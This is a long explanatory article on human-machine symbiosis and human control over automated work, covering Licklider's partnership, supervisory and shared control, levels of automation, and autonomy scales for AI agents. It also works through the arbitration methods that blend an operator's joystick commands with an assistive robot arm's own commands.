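# Human-Machine Symbiosis and Human Control over Automated Work

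## What human-machine symbiosis means and what counts as control

Human-machine symbiosis is a close partnership between a person and a machine in which each does what the other does badly or slowly. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider applied the biological term to people thinking with the help of computers. Researchers have since studied related partnerships in aircraft, chemical plants, cars, operating theatres and warehouses, and lately with AI agents, which are programs that work through many steps of a task on their own. In most of these settings, a machine has taken over something a person used to do by hand, and the person becomes an operator who directs the machine, shares the controls with it or supervises it while it works. How much control the operator keeps depends partly on the machine and partly on what "control" means, since the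 word covers several abilities and an operator may have only some of them.

### Licklider's partnership

In 1960, Licklider hoped that human brains and computers would become about as tightly coupled as a species of fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree relies on that one insect for pollination, and the insect's larva feeds inside the fig. Such a coupling with computers was still a long way off. Licklider wrote that a commander who wanted a computer's help in a battle would formulate the problem one day, spend the next with a programmer, and get 47 seconds of calculation the following week, after the battle was over.

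In the partnership he proposed, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results. They would also handle rare situations that no program covered. Each is very unlikely, but the chance that one of them will occur is often too large to ignore. The computer would do the routine work between decisions: turning hypotheses into models, testing them against data, running simulations and plotting graphs. It could also evaluate courses of action where the statistics allowed, and play a secondary role in diagnosis and pattern-matching.

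His evidence for this division was an informal study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957, he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by searching for information, calculating, plotting, or teaching an assistant to plot. Once he had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise. No two had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the data and then a few seconds finding the answer. He was also embarrassed to find that he often chose problems according to how much clerical work they would take.

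Licklider admitted that the sampling was inadequate, and he cut the plan back because keeping the records took so much time. The 85 per cent figure is weak evidence of how other researchers spent their days. It also counts only hours and doesn't measure how well a machine would have done the same work. Still, the study gives some reason to think that a machine could take on the kind of chores that left at least one scientist less time to think.

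Licklider expected the partnership to last for a "fairly long interim", and was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Even when he said that people would set the goals, he added "at least in the early years". His list of human tasks was therefore a forecast about the machines of a certain period, and his argument doesn't permanently reserve tasks such as forming hypotheses for people. He also noticed that instructions to computers specified every step, while instructions to people specified a goal and left the steps to them. He wanted computers that could take goals, as AI agents now do.

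Licklider distinguished symbiosis from what he called "humanly extended machines". Their designers had aimed for full automation and fallen short, leaving people to do mainly what could not feasibly be automated. Many jobs alongside robots fit that label better than they fit symbiosis. Erik Nieves, who heads the warehouse robotics firm Plus One Robotics, told Ames, in *Human workers take on new roles in a world of warehouse robots*, that his industry's practice of keeping a person on hand grew out of factory tasks that were "almost automatable".

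### Four ways to run a pallet robot

A robot arm that lifts boxes off a conveyor and stacks them on a pallet is under direct control when an operator moves it with a joystick. The operator does not need to be nearby. The forklift drivers Ames describes, who steer by live video from an office cubicle, are as much in direct control as a driver in the seat.

Under shared autonomy, operator and robot act on the same movement at the same time. The operator pushes the arm towards a gap in the stack while the software aligns the box with its neighbours and slows the arm near the edge, so the arm follows a path that neither would have produced alone. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, call this "shared control" and define it narrowly as a person and a robot acting together in one cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could do alone under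 ideal circumstances. This excludes warning lights, which only inform, and traded control, in which the person and robot take turns. As a design rule, Abbink and colleagues add that the operator should sense directly how the robot is altering a command, without having to wait and see where the box lands. They expect shared control to avoid many of the problems of traded control, but concede that solid evidence for this was lacking.

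Under supervisory control, the operator enters the order and the stacking pattern, then watches while the robot picks, lifts and places. The robot has to reach only some goals by itself, and the operator supplies the next goal or fixes problems. At Plus One, remote supervisors called "crew chiefs" sit in San Antonio and watch video of warehouse robots in distant cities. According to Ames, they can get a stuck robot working again with a mouse click. If a vacuum cup blows out or a carton bursts, they call someone in the building.

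With full automation, nobody takes part in the task while it runs. Inbound Logistics' *Warehouse Robots At Your Service* (2026) describes a deployment close to this, in which one robot system unloads mixed freight from trailers, another builds pallets downstream, and each makes its own decisions. A single machine can also switch between arrangements during a shift, for instance when a supervisor takes over a jammed arm by joystick and then lets the robot continue.

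### In the loop and on the loop

People who write about automation use the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" in conflicting ways. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a causal test to distinguish them. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default but the person can prevent or change the result. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

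The operator is in the loop if the pallet robot waits for approval before placing each box, and on the loop if the robot displays the planned position for three seconds and goes ahead unless the operator objects. The best-known scale of automation, which has ten levels, puts these two designs at adjacent levels. But if the operator walks away, the robot that needs approval stops, while the other keeps stacking boxes.

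The warehouse industry's use of "human in the loop" fails this test, because it applies the term to a crew chief even though the robots move ordinary boxes without one. The work depends on the crew chief only when a robot meets something it cannot handle and waits for instructions. Whether the label fits therefore depends on which process it describes. Baum and Laux illustrate this with a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrules it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for the driver to intervene.

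Being in the loop does not guarantee more control than being on it. An operator who clicks "approve" on every box without looking is in the loop but oversees nothing, and Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may give better protection. That person can set a maximum stack height before the shift begins, halt the arm during it, or review the week's dropped boxes afterwards and change the settings, though only halting the arm can save a box already in the air.

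### Five things "control" can mean

Someone who claims to control the pallet robot might mean any of five things: they choose the goal, such as which boxes go to which customer; they choose the action, such as which box to place next and in which corner; they carry out the action; they can notice an error; or they can stop or reverse it. The arrangements divide these roughly as follows.

| | Direct control | Shared autonomy | Supervisory control | Full automation |
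|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Operator | Operator | Operator | The firm, in advance |
| Choosing the action | Operator | Operator and robot | Robot, within the operator's instructions | Robot |
| Carrying it out | Robot, following each hand movement | Robot, following a combined command | Robot | Robot |
| Noticing an error | Operator | Operator and sensors | Sensors, and the operator if the screen shows it | Sensors, or whoever unloads the pallet |
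| Stopping or reversing it | Operator | Operator or robot | Operator, if there is time | Automatic stop; people only afterwards |

Under supervisory control, an operator's real position can differ from their formal position in the last two rows, partly because they have little time to act. Automated Warehouse's *Plus One Robotics, beRobox launch DepalOne system for depalletizing* gives the speed of a commercial cell that loads and unloads pallets as 500 to 700 packages an hour, or one every five to seven seconds. To prevent a bad placement, an operator has to see the box, judge its position, decide and press the button within that interval. An operator watching four such cells has less than two seconds per box.

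An operator can lack the knowledge to intervene even when there is plenty of time. A camera shows a carton's size and position but not its weight. If the warehouse database lists a heavy carton as light, the robot may set it on top of something fragile, and the placement will look correct on the screen. The operator has the right to stop the arm but sees no reason to. The mistake comes to light when the stack leans, perhaps in a lorry. A stop button is of little use by then, because it can halt the robot but cannot undo work the robot has already done.

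Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions that a person must meet to reduce risk reliably:

- causal power, meaning some action that would make a real difference;
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation and of what to do about it;
- self-control, which includes being able to keep paying attention;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to prevent the harm.

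A stop button on a factory robot is one of their examples of causal power. A broken button gives only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that by default ignores what the person does. The operator with the mislabelled carton has a working button but lacks epistemic access. Another operator might understand the machine perfectly but stop paying attention after hours of watching it work correctly, or hesitate to stop it because each stoppage costs the team its bonus.

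Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions are together enough to make a person morally responsible. On that view, blaming the collapsed pallet on an operator who had no way of knowing about the carton is hard to justify, though employers may do it anyway. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

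In November 2023 a robot that put boxes on pallets killed a man at a vegetable packaging plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check whether this one was working properly. Its arms gripped him and pressed him against the conveyor belt. CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) quotes a police official who said the robot was not sophisticated enough to have "confused a human with a box". Its sensors identified boxes, and camera footage indicated that the man had moved close with a box in his hands, which probably triggered it. Police were still considering both a defect and human error, so fault had not been established. Neither his work in the trade nor his assignment to check the machine gave him the means to stop it in time.

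### Trust, reliance and oversight

An operator's decision to step in also depends on what they expect of the machine. *Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, defines trust as a person's attitude that a machine will help them reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they have something to lose. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which means using the machine's output or leaving it to act. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust the pallet robot and still stack six boxes by hand because setting up the robot would take longer. Another may distrust it but leave it running because three other machines need attention. Whether operators use a machine is therefore an unreliable measure of whether they trust it.

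Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See call the mismatches overtrust, where trust exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust, where it falls short of them. Trust can also be more or less specific. For example, an operator may have good reason to leave the robot alone with cartons but watch it closely when sacks come down the belt.

Oversight means monitoring a machine's work with the information, time and authority to correct or stop it. Gaube and colleagues add that oversight of AI systems must be deliberate. An organisation must assign people to the task and train them for it, and the oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding forms. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that this is hardest for people whom automation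 has left out of practice. In error detection, the person must recognise bad output while the system is still running normally. In synergy, the person must correct errors and leave good output unchanged, well enough that person and machine together do better than either would alone.

The EU's AI Act makes some of these abilities design requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The requirement is not yet in force. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

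## Dividing a task between person and machine

Before an operator can oversee a machine, a designer has to decide which parts of the work the machine will do. Engineers call this function allocation, and their first well-known attempt at a general answer came from air traffic control.

### Fitts's list

In 1951, the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the design of future systems for air navigation and traffic control. He and nine co-authors listed 11 abilities, judging people better at six and machines better at five. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the original list.

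| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
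| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Both columns of the 1951 list compare people with "present-day machines", and Fitts and his co-authors warned that they could not foresee what machines would be able to do later. Some entries have since reversed. A database holds far more than anyone can remember, and a camera with suitable software can pick out flaws on parts that move too fast for the eye. An engineer who took the list literally today, automating everything on the right and leaving everything on the left to a person, would give people some jobs that machines now do better. A corrected list would also go out of date, perhaps within the working life of the plant built around it.

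De Winter and Dodou defend the rule behind the list's entries: automate a function if the machine surpasses the person, and otherwise don't. That rule applies however the machines change. But they concede a good deal to the critics by presenting it as a scientific theory that explains choices designers have already made, not as a guide to making new ones. Practitioners used it as a guide anyway. De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review in which the list and its variants were still the most widely used allocation technique.

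Another objection is that the two columns imply a designer can move a task from person to machine without changing the work that remains. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, two researchers on safety in complex systems, argued that automating a task creates new and often unexpected human strengths and weaknesses. Someone who used to measure parts by hand, for example, now has to judge whether to believe a machine's measurements. Fitts's report did list training and the upkeep of skills as considerations, but the two-column list has no place for them.

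### Ten levels

The list also has no place for a task that person and machine do between them. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, where the computer might do anything from nothing to nearly everything. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, most people at the time thought of a system as either automated or not, and the two engineers proposed levels of automation to counter that view. A level of automation is how much of a decision or action the machine handles without the person. In the short wording that later became standard, the ten levels run roughly as follows:

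1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts alone.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
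9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The steps on the scale measure different things. Between levels 2 and 4, the computer narrows the choice. At level 5 it can act once the person approves, and at level 6 it can act without a reply. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person hears afterwards. Going from level 6 to level 7 costs the operator the chance to prevent a mistake, while going from 8 to 9 costs some information, yet each is one step on the scale. The scale also has little to do with how people find out what is going on. For example, a sonar that locates a wreck and software that identifies it could be used at almost any of the ten levels.

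### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system can be highly automated at acquiring information and barely automated at selecting a decision.

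They also proposed a procedure for choosing the levels. The designer picks the stages to automate, gives each a provisional level, and then considers how those levels would affect the operator. These effects are the four primary criteria. Mental workload is how much effort the job demands. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Complacency is checking a machine less than the task requires because it has usually worked, and skill degradation is the loss of abilities the operator no longer practises. If a provisional level does badly on these criteria, the designer changes it and assesses it again. The designer then applies secondary criteria, including how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be, and may change the levels again.

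For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues were willing to automate much of the work of gathering and analyzing information, provided the equipment proved reliable. In risky situations, they wanted to automate decision-making no further than level 4, where the computer suggests an option and the controller decides what to do.

### Scoring a sorting cell

Suppose a robotic cell inspects metal castings and sorts them into three bins. One casting arrives every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, and a single operator is in charge.

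| Stage | What happens in the cell | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Cameras photograph each casting from six sides | High |
| Analysing information | Software marks possible cracks and estimates their length | High |
| Deciding | Software proposes "accept", "rework" or "scrap", and the operator approves or changes it | Medium (5 on the ten-level scale) |
| Acting | A robot arm puts the casting in the bin | High |

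Now the firm raises the decision stage to level 7 and changes nothing else. The software picks the bin, the arm moves the casting, and a line appears in a log on the operator's screen.

The operator no longer has to give 360 approvals an hour, and the belt no longer stops while they puzzle over a difficult casting. They could use the time this saves to find out why cracks keep appearing on one side, or to run a second cell.

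At level 7, the operator loses the chance to correct a decision before it takes effect. If the software is wrong about one casting in 200, it makes nearly two mistakes an hour. At level 5, the arm waited for the operator to review each of those decisions. At level 7, the operator has to find the mistakes among 360 log entries. They can recover a good casting from the scrap bin until someone empties it, but a cracked one in the "accept" bin may already be on its way to a customer. After some months, they will also have had little practice at judging borderline cracks. Level 5 would have protected them less if they had approved everything out of habit, but it at least gave them a reason to look at each casting.

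On the primary criteria, then, the change reduces workload but risks some loss of awareness and skill. The choice may therefore depend on the secondary criteria. If the castings are hinges for garden gates, a mistake costs a few pounds and level 7 is probably fine. If they are brake parts, a missed crack could kill someone, so the firm might keep level 5 for anything with a marked crack and let the arm sort only the unmarked castings. It would then need a separate check for cracks the software fails to mark.

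### What the scores leave out

The cell's analysis stage scored "high" both before and after the change. Before it, the operator looked at the marked photographs every ten seconds. Afterwards, whole shifts might pass without anyone opening them. The score describes only the software, so it stayed the same even though the software's role in the work changed.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, who study teamwork between people and robots, make this objection more generally. They argue that design should focus on how each party depends on the other, whereas a level describes only how much the machine does. Their alternative, coactive design, begins with a table that lists, for each piece of work, who can do it, who could help, and what each party would need to see, predict or direct for the help to succeed. In the sorting cell, one such piece is telling a crack from a smear of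 oil. The software can't do this reliably from a photograph, but the operator can do it in two seconds with a rag if the arm holds out the casting. A designer could score all four stages correctly without learning that the arm needs to make this movement.

Van Tuijn describes a related method that uses diagrams called team design patterns to show roles and responsibilities, with further patterns to show how authority shifts as the work proceeds. These methods require more from the designer than a score does. The industrial engineer David Kaber notes in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019) that coactive design requires data on what each party can do and on the planned flow of work, which a firm may not have when it first sketches a machine.

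### Whether levels predict anything

The procedure of Parasuraman and colleagues works only if a designer can predict how a level of automation will affect the operator. Kaber, who had published a set of levels with Mica Endsley in 1999, later acknowledged that experiments on levels had produced conflicting results. He proposed more detailed levels that describe how people respond under each one, in both normal and abnormal conditions. The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published his paper with a set of replies. In one, quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Sheridan himself wrote that a science of function allocation "may be an unachievable objective".

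Jamieson and Skraaning went further in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* and proposed that researchers consider abandoning levels. Over about twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, they had found the models little use for predicting how operators performed.

Jamieson and Skraaning base much of their case on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which had found that the degree of automation predicts performance, workload and situation awareness. Only four of the 18 experiments included participants who weren't students. Jamieson and Skraaning combined those four with their own experiment on licensed nuclear operators and examined the rank correlations, where 1 means that a measure always rises with automation and −1 that it always falls. For routine performance, the correlation was 1 among airline pilots using a full simulator, −0.816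 among military personnel routing unmanned aircraft, and zero in the other three experiments. Situation awareness showed no relation to automation in three experiments. Among the nuclear operators it rose with automation, contrary to the usual worry that it falls.

The comparison covers only five experiments. A zero means only that no difference reached statistical significance, and a study with a handful of experts can easily miss a moderate effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also have doubts about the ranking method, which they borrowed from the meta-analysis. Their comparison shows that the evidence for complex work is thin and inconsistent, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use levels to design a nuclear control room, but it doesn't show that the level makes no difference in such work. They accept that levels may predict well in simple settings, such as tasks that students can learn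 in a few hours.

Researchers continued to argue about what happens when automation fails. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reported another nuclear simulator experiment by the same pair. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not properly tested the prediction it was meant to refute.

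Jamieson and Skraaning also describe practitioners who tried levels of automation and gave them up. Several airlines wrote policies that defined levels of cockpit automation as a strict hierarchy. They revised the policies after using them, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, which can't be ranked from low to high. At a 2014 workshop on drilling, a software architect from the oil-services company Schlumberger asked whether anyone present found levels useful, and nobody said yes. The airlines' experience is better evidence than this anecdote, since they had used the scheme and could say where it failed.

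### Control as a separate dimension

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) puts automation and human control on two separate axes, each running from low to high. He argues that placing them at opposite ends of a single line leads designers to believe that every increase in automation must reduce human control.

Airbags and pacemakers combine high automation with low human control, because nobody has time to intervene. Riding a bicycle or playing the piano involves high human control and low automation, which is how people want it. A mousetrap has little of either. For most complex and poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman wants designers to aim for high levels of both. One of his examples is the surgical robot, which lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach.

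He also warns against too much automation and too much human control. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system, MCAS, that depended on a single sensor. The manual did not mention MCAS, and Boeing had not trained pilots to override it. Too much human control can also be deadly, so an interlock on jet aircraft keeps pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

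Suppose the sorting cell's decision stage stays at level 7, but the firm gives the operator a dial to set the crack length at which the cell scraps a casting, a preview of how a new setting would have sorted last week's castings, and a button to hold a full bin back from dispatch. The cell is as automated as before, but the operator has more control over what leaves the factory. For each casting, though, there is still a trade-off between automation and control, because the arm either waits for the operator or acts without them. Shneiderman is therefore right about control over the whole system, but the ten levels still accurately describe a single decision.

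Critics of levels of automation don't agree on what should replace them. Shneiderman rejects the idea, which he attributes to Johnson and colleagues, that computers are "teammates" or "co-active partners". He thinks talk of partnership obscures the fact that people are responsible.

### Levels as a vocabulary

The best defence of levels makes a more modest claim than the 2000 procedure did. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* answers the complaint that the ten levels gave no design guidance by saying that Sheridan and Verplank never meant them to. The levels do offer a compact way to state a proposal. From "level 5 for scrap, level 7 for accept", an engineer, a manager and a safety inspector can tell what the arm will do and when it will wait, and they can disagree about it before anyone builds anything.

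In later work, Kaber recommends using levels of automation at the concept stage, to identify which divisions of work are feasible and make a first projection of the results. For detailed design and testing, he adds other methods, including coactive design. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, sees a larger role for levels, arguing that a model of the trade-offs between degrees of automation, simplified in some respects and elaborated in others, can still help designers.

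Kaber had argued that levels were handy and that researchers should hesitate to discard them without a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model which predicts badly isn't handy, and that keeping it discourages people from looking for a better one. This is a strong argument against using levels to forecast an operator's performance. It is much weaker against using them to describe what a machine will do, since a description can be accurate without predicting the operator's performance. But a single number can't adequately describe a cockpit whose features pilots combine freely.

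### Scales for AI agents

Researchers have drawn up similar scales for AI agents. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes six levels, from no AI to AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and finally agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, instead names five levels after the user's role. An "operator" directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A "collaborator" plans and works alongside the agent. A "consultant" gives advice and preferences while the agent leads, an "approver" signs off on risky steps, and an "observer" watches and can switch the agent off.

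The scale from Feng and colleagues partly meets the objection from Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, since each level describes something the person does. Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. Their scale therefore need not become outdated as Fitts's list did, because a firm can install a more capable agent and still require approval for the same steps.

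The other objections still apply. The five roles form a single scale on which the user does less at each step, which is the trade-off Shneiderman rejects. Feng and colleagues also based the levels on argument and examples. They did not test whether an approver catches more of an agent's mistakes than an observer does, so a firm that picks a level still has to find out how well its people will perform at that level.

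A single level doesn't fit a whole agent either. A programmer might let a coding agent read any file without asking, edit a test copy freely, and change the live service only with permission. The programmer is an observer for the first two and an approver for the third, all within ten minutes. To describe this arrangement, the firm needs to list permissions for each kind of action, much as the airlines needed a policy that let pilots choose each cockpit feature separately.

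## How a robot combines a person's commands with its own

A list of permissions can assign whole actions to either the person or the machine, but it can't divide a single movement that the two make together, as they do under shared autonomy. If an operator pushes a joystick left while the robot's software steers right, the arm can make only one motion. Arbitration is the rule that sets how much each command counts.

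Much of the research concerns assistive arms for people who have little use of their own arms. The hand of an assistive arm can move in three directions and turn about three axes. A joystick controls only two of these six movements at once, so the operator has to keep pressing a button to switch to another pair. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) cites interviews with users of these arms, who generally didn't try to eat with them because it took too much effort.

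### From the joystick to the arm

A shared-autonomy system repeats five steps many times a second:

1. It reads the input. The direction and force of the push on the joystick give the speed at which the operator wants the hand to move.
2. It infers the goal. The operator has a particular cup in mind, and the software compares the push with the positions of the cups that the camera has found.
3. It computes assistance, meaning a motion that would bring the hand closer to the likely goal or goals.
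4. It arbitrates between the operator's command and the assistance.
5. It acts. The arm moves a little, the operator sees the result and adjusts the joystick, and the software reads the new input.

The system that Javdani and colleagues built goes round this loop 50 times a second.

Most systems infer the operator's goal from what the operator is already doing, rather than asking, because many goals lie on a continuous range, such as where to put down a glass or how large a bite to cut, and nobody can specify those precisely in advance. Javdani and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which having to state every goal made people and robots work together less well.

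### Blending by confidence

The best-known arbitration rule is linear blending, also called policy blending:

motion = (1 − α) · operator's command + α · robot's command

The weight α runs from 0, where the operator has full control, to 1, where the robot does. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa formalised the rule in 2013 and showed that many older methods are special cases of it. For example, when a method has the robot take over completely at some point, α jumps from 0 to 1.

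α usually depends on the software's confidence in its estimate of the goal. One simple measure of confidence is 1 − d/D, where d is the distance from the hand to the nearest possible target and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. Suppose D is 30 centimetres and α equals the confidence. The robot's command then has a weight of 0.2 when the hand is 24 centimetres from a cup and 0.8 when it is 6 centimetres away, so the operator does most of the steering across the table and the robot does most of the final alignment.

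Blending can fail even when both commands are good, because the rule doesn't include a check on where the averaged command leads. Suppose a post stands directly in the arm's path. The operator steers forward and left to pass the post on one side, while the robot plans to go forward and right to pass it on the other. With sideways movement written first, the operator's command is (−1, 1) and the robot's is (1, 1). If α is 0.5, the average is (0, 1), which drives the arm straight into the post.

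The other weakness is that help often comes late. These systems predict a single goal before they assist, so they do little until the prediction is fairly certain. On a crowded table, that may not happen until the hand has almost reached the goal.

### Helping before the goal is certain

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, proposed a method that keeps a probability for each possible goal and computes assistance for all of them together, so it doesn't have to settle on one.

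The software assumes that people tend to choose commands that get them to their goal with a low total penalty. This total is close to travel time, because each moment far from the goal adds a fixed penalty, which falls towards zero over the last stretch. For each possible goal, the software calculates how much higher the route's total penalty would be with the person's command than with the best available one. The probability that someone with that goal would give that command falls exponentially as this difference grows. The software then uses these probabilities and Bayes' rule to update its belief about the person's goal.

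Suppose an arm faces two bins, one at 45 degrees to the left and one at 45 degrees to the right, and the software starts with equal probabilities. The operator pushes the joystick forward and somewhat to the left. This push has an extra cost of 0.2 if they want the left bin and 1.2 if they want the right one. The probability of the left bin becomes

e^−0.2 / (e^−0.2 + e^−1.2) = 0.819 / (0.819 + 0.301) = 0.73

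and the right bin gets the remaining 0.27.

A system that waits for a probability of 0.8 gives no help at this point. Javdani and colleagues' method picks the robot action that minimises the expected cost over both bins. Far from the goals, this amounts to a pull of strength 1 towards each bin, weighted by that bin's probability. Before weighting, each pull has forward and sideways parts of 0.71. The weighted forward parts add up to 0.73 × 0.71 + 0.27 × 0.71 = 0.71. The weighted sideways parts oppose each other, leaving 0.73 × 0.71 − 0.27 × 0.71 = 0.33 to the left.

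The arm can move forward at full strength because moving forward helps whichever bin the operator wants. It would have done so even before the first push, when the probabilities were equal and the sideways pulls cancelled out. If a second push had the same extra costs as the first, the left bin's probability would rise to 0.88, and the system with the threshold would begin to help.

The software must use only the operator's commands to update its belief about which bin the operator wants. If it also counted the arm's own movement as evidence, an early guess in favour of the left bin would lead it to move the arm left, and it would then treat that movement as further evidence for the left bin.

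Finding the best action is much harder than the example suggests. It requires considering every way the operator might act later, what each command would reveal, and how the robot should respond. With continuous positions and movements, nobody can compute this in practice. Javdani and colleagues use an approximation called hindsight optimisation. For each goal, the software calculates what the rest of the task would cost if that goal were known to be the right one from the next moment on, then averages these costs using the belief. The average is never higher than the true expected cost, because the calculation assumes that the uncertainty is about to disappear.

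That assumption is also the method's main limit, because it means the robot never acts to gain information. If one cup is directly behind another as seen from the hand, a push towards the far cup looks much like a push towards the near one. Moving the hand to one side would separate the two directions, so the operator's next push would reveal which cup they wanted. The hindsight calculation gives this detour no value for revealing the goal, since it assumes the robot will learn the goal anyway. Javdani and colleagues accept the limit because operators give commands continually, which usually reveals the goal, and because people find it frustrating when a machine treats them as a source of answers.

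Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, searched a simulator for layouts and joystick inputs that would make the method fail. Their simulated operator followed a straight path to a bottle, with sideways errors of up to five centimetres at five points. The robot went to the wrong bottle when the input was very noisy. If two bottles stood in a column in front of it, it sometimes never reached the right one, even with almost perfect input. They reproduced some of the failures on a real arm and traced them to details of the implementation, so a better version might avoid them.

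The tested version also did not solve the problem of the post. The method can in principle, because it chooses the robot's action in light of the operator's command and can assign a high cost to collisions. But Javdani and colleagues left collisions out of their cost function, and the arm carried out the sum of the operator's command and the assistance, so two safe commands could still have combined to cause a collision.

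### Grasping cups and spearing food

Javdani and colleagues first compared hindsight optimisation with blending in a study of ten people who had experience in robotics but hadn't used either system. Each used a pair of joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each method. With hindsight optimisation, they were significantly faster and moved the joysticks less, but felt significantly less in control.

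Participants rated which system they preferred on a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for hindsight optimisation, and their average answer was 2.9. With so few people, this leaning towards blending wasn't statistically significant, but it was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The participants knew that hindsight optimisation was quick. One had learned to work a little faster with it but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

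Joystick recordings suggest why people preferred different methods. Some of those who preferred the hindsight method let the robot do most of the steering and pushed only enough to indicate the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the hindsight method's assistance, apparently because they would have taken a different route, though one of them was still faster with it. The recordings also undermine the hindsight method's assumption that operators steer as they would without help.

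The later feeding study used a harder and more realistic task. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people and analysed data from 22. Participants used a two-axis joystick and a commercial assistive arm to place a fork above one of three bites of food, and the robot then speared and served the bite. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy.

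| | What the operator did | Speed | Felt control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Steered throughout | Slowest, along with blending | Highest |
| Blending | Steered, with help once the goal was clear | No significant gain over direct control | Second |
| Hindsight optimisation | Steered, with help from the start | Faster than blending and direct control | Third |
| Full autonomy | Nothing, and the robot chose the bite | Fastest | Lowest |

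Hindsight optimisation also had a significantly higher success rate than direct control or blending. Its average was slightly higher than full autonomy's, but that difference could easily be chance, and the autonomous robot only had to spear a bite it chose itself. Eight of the 22 people never switched joystick modes with the hindsight method, because the robot had already turned the fork.

This time people liked the faster form of shared autonomy, hindsight optimisation, more than blending and ranked it higher, although they felt less in control with it. The difficult part of the task, turning the fork to point downwards, came at the beginning. Blending gave no help for 69 per cent of the time, and it took 29.4 seconds on average for its confidence to be high enough to start helping. By then, one participant said, "most of the hard work was done by me".

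Speed alone doesn't explain the preferences, however. On average, people ranked direct control above full autonomy even though it was worse on every measure of performance, but the difference in ranking wasn't significant. Many disliked having no choice of food, and one complained that the robot "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

Together, the studies suggest that people will give up some control for help with a task they find difficult, but are less willing to do so for one they can manage. The comparison is loose because the studies also differed in their participants, robots and joysticks. Neither included the disabled people these arms are designed for.

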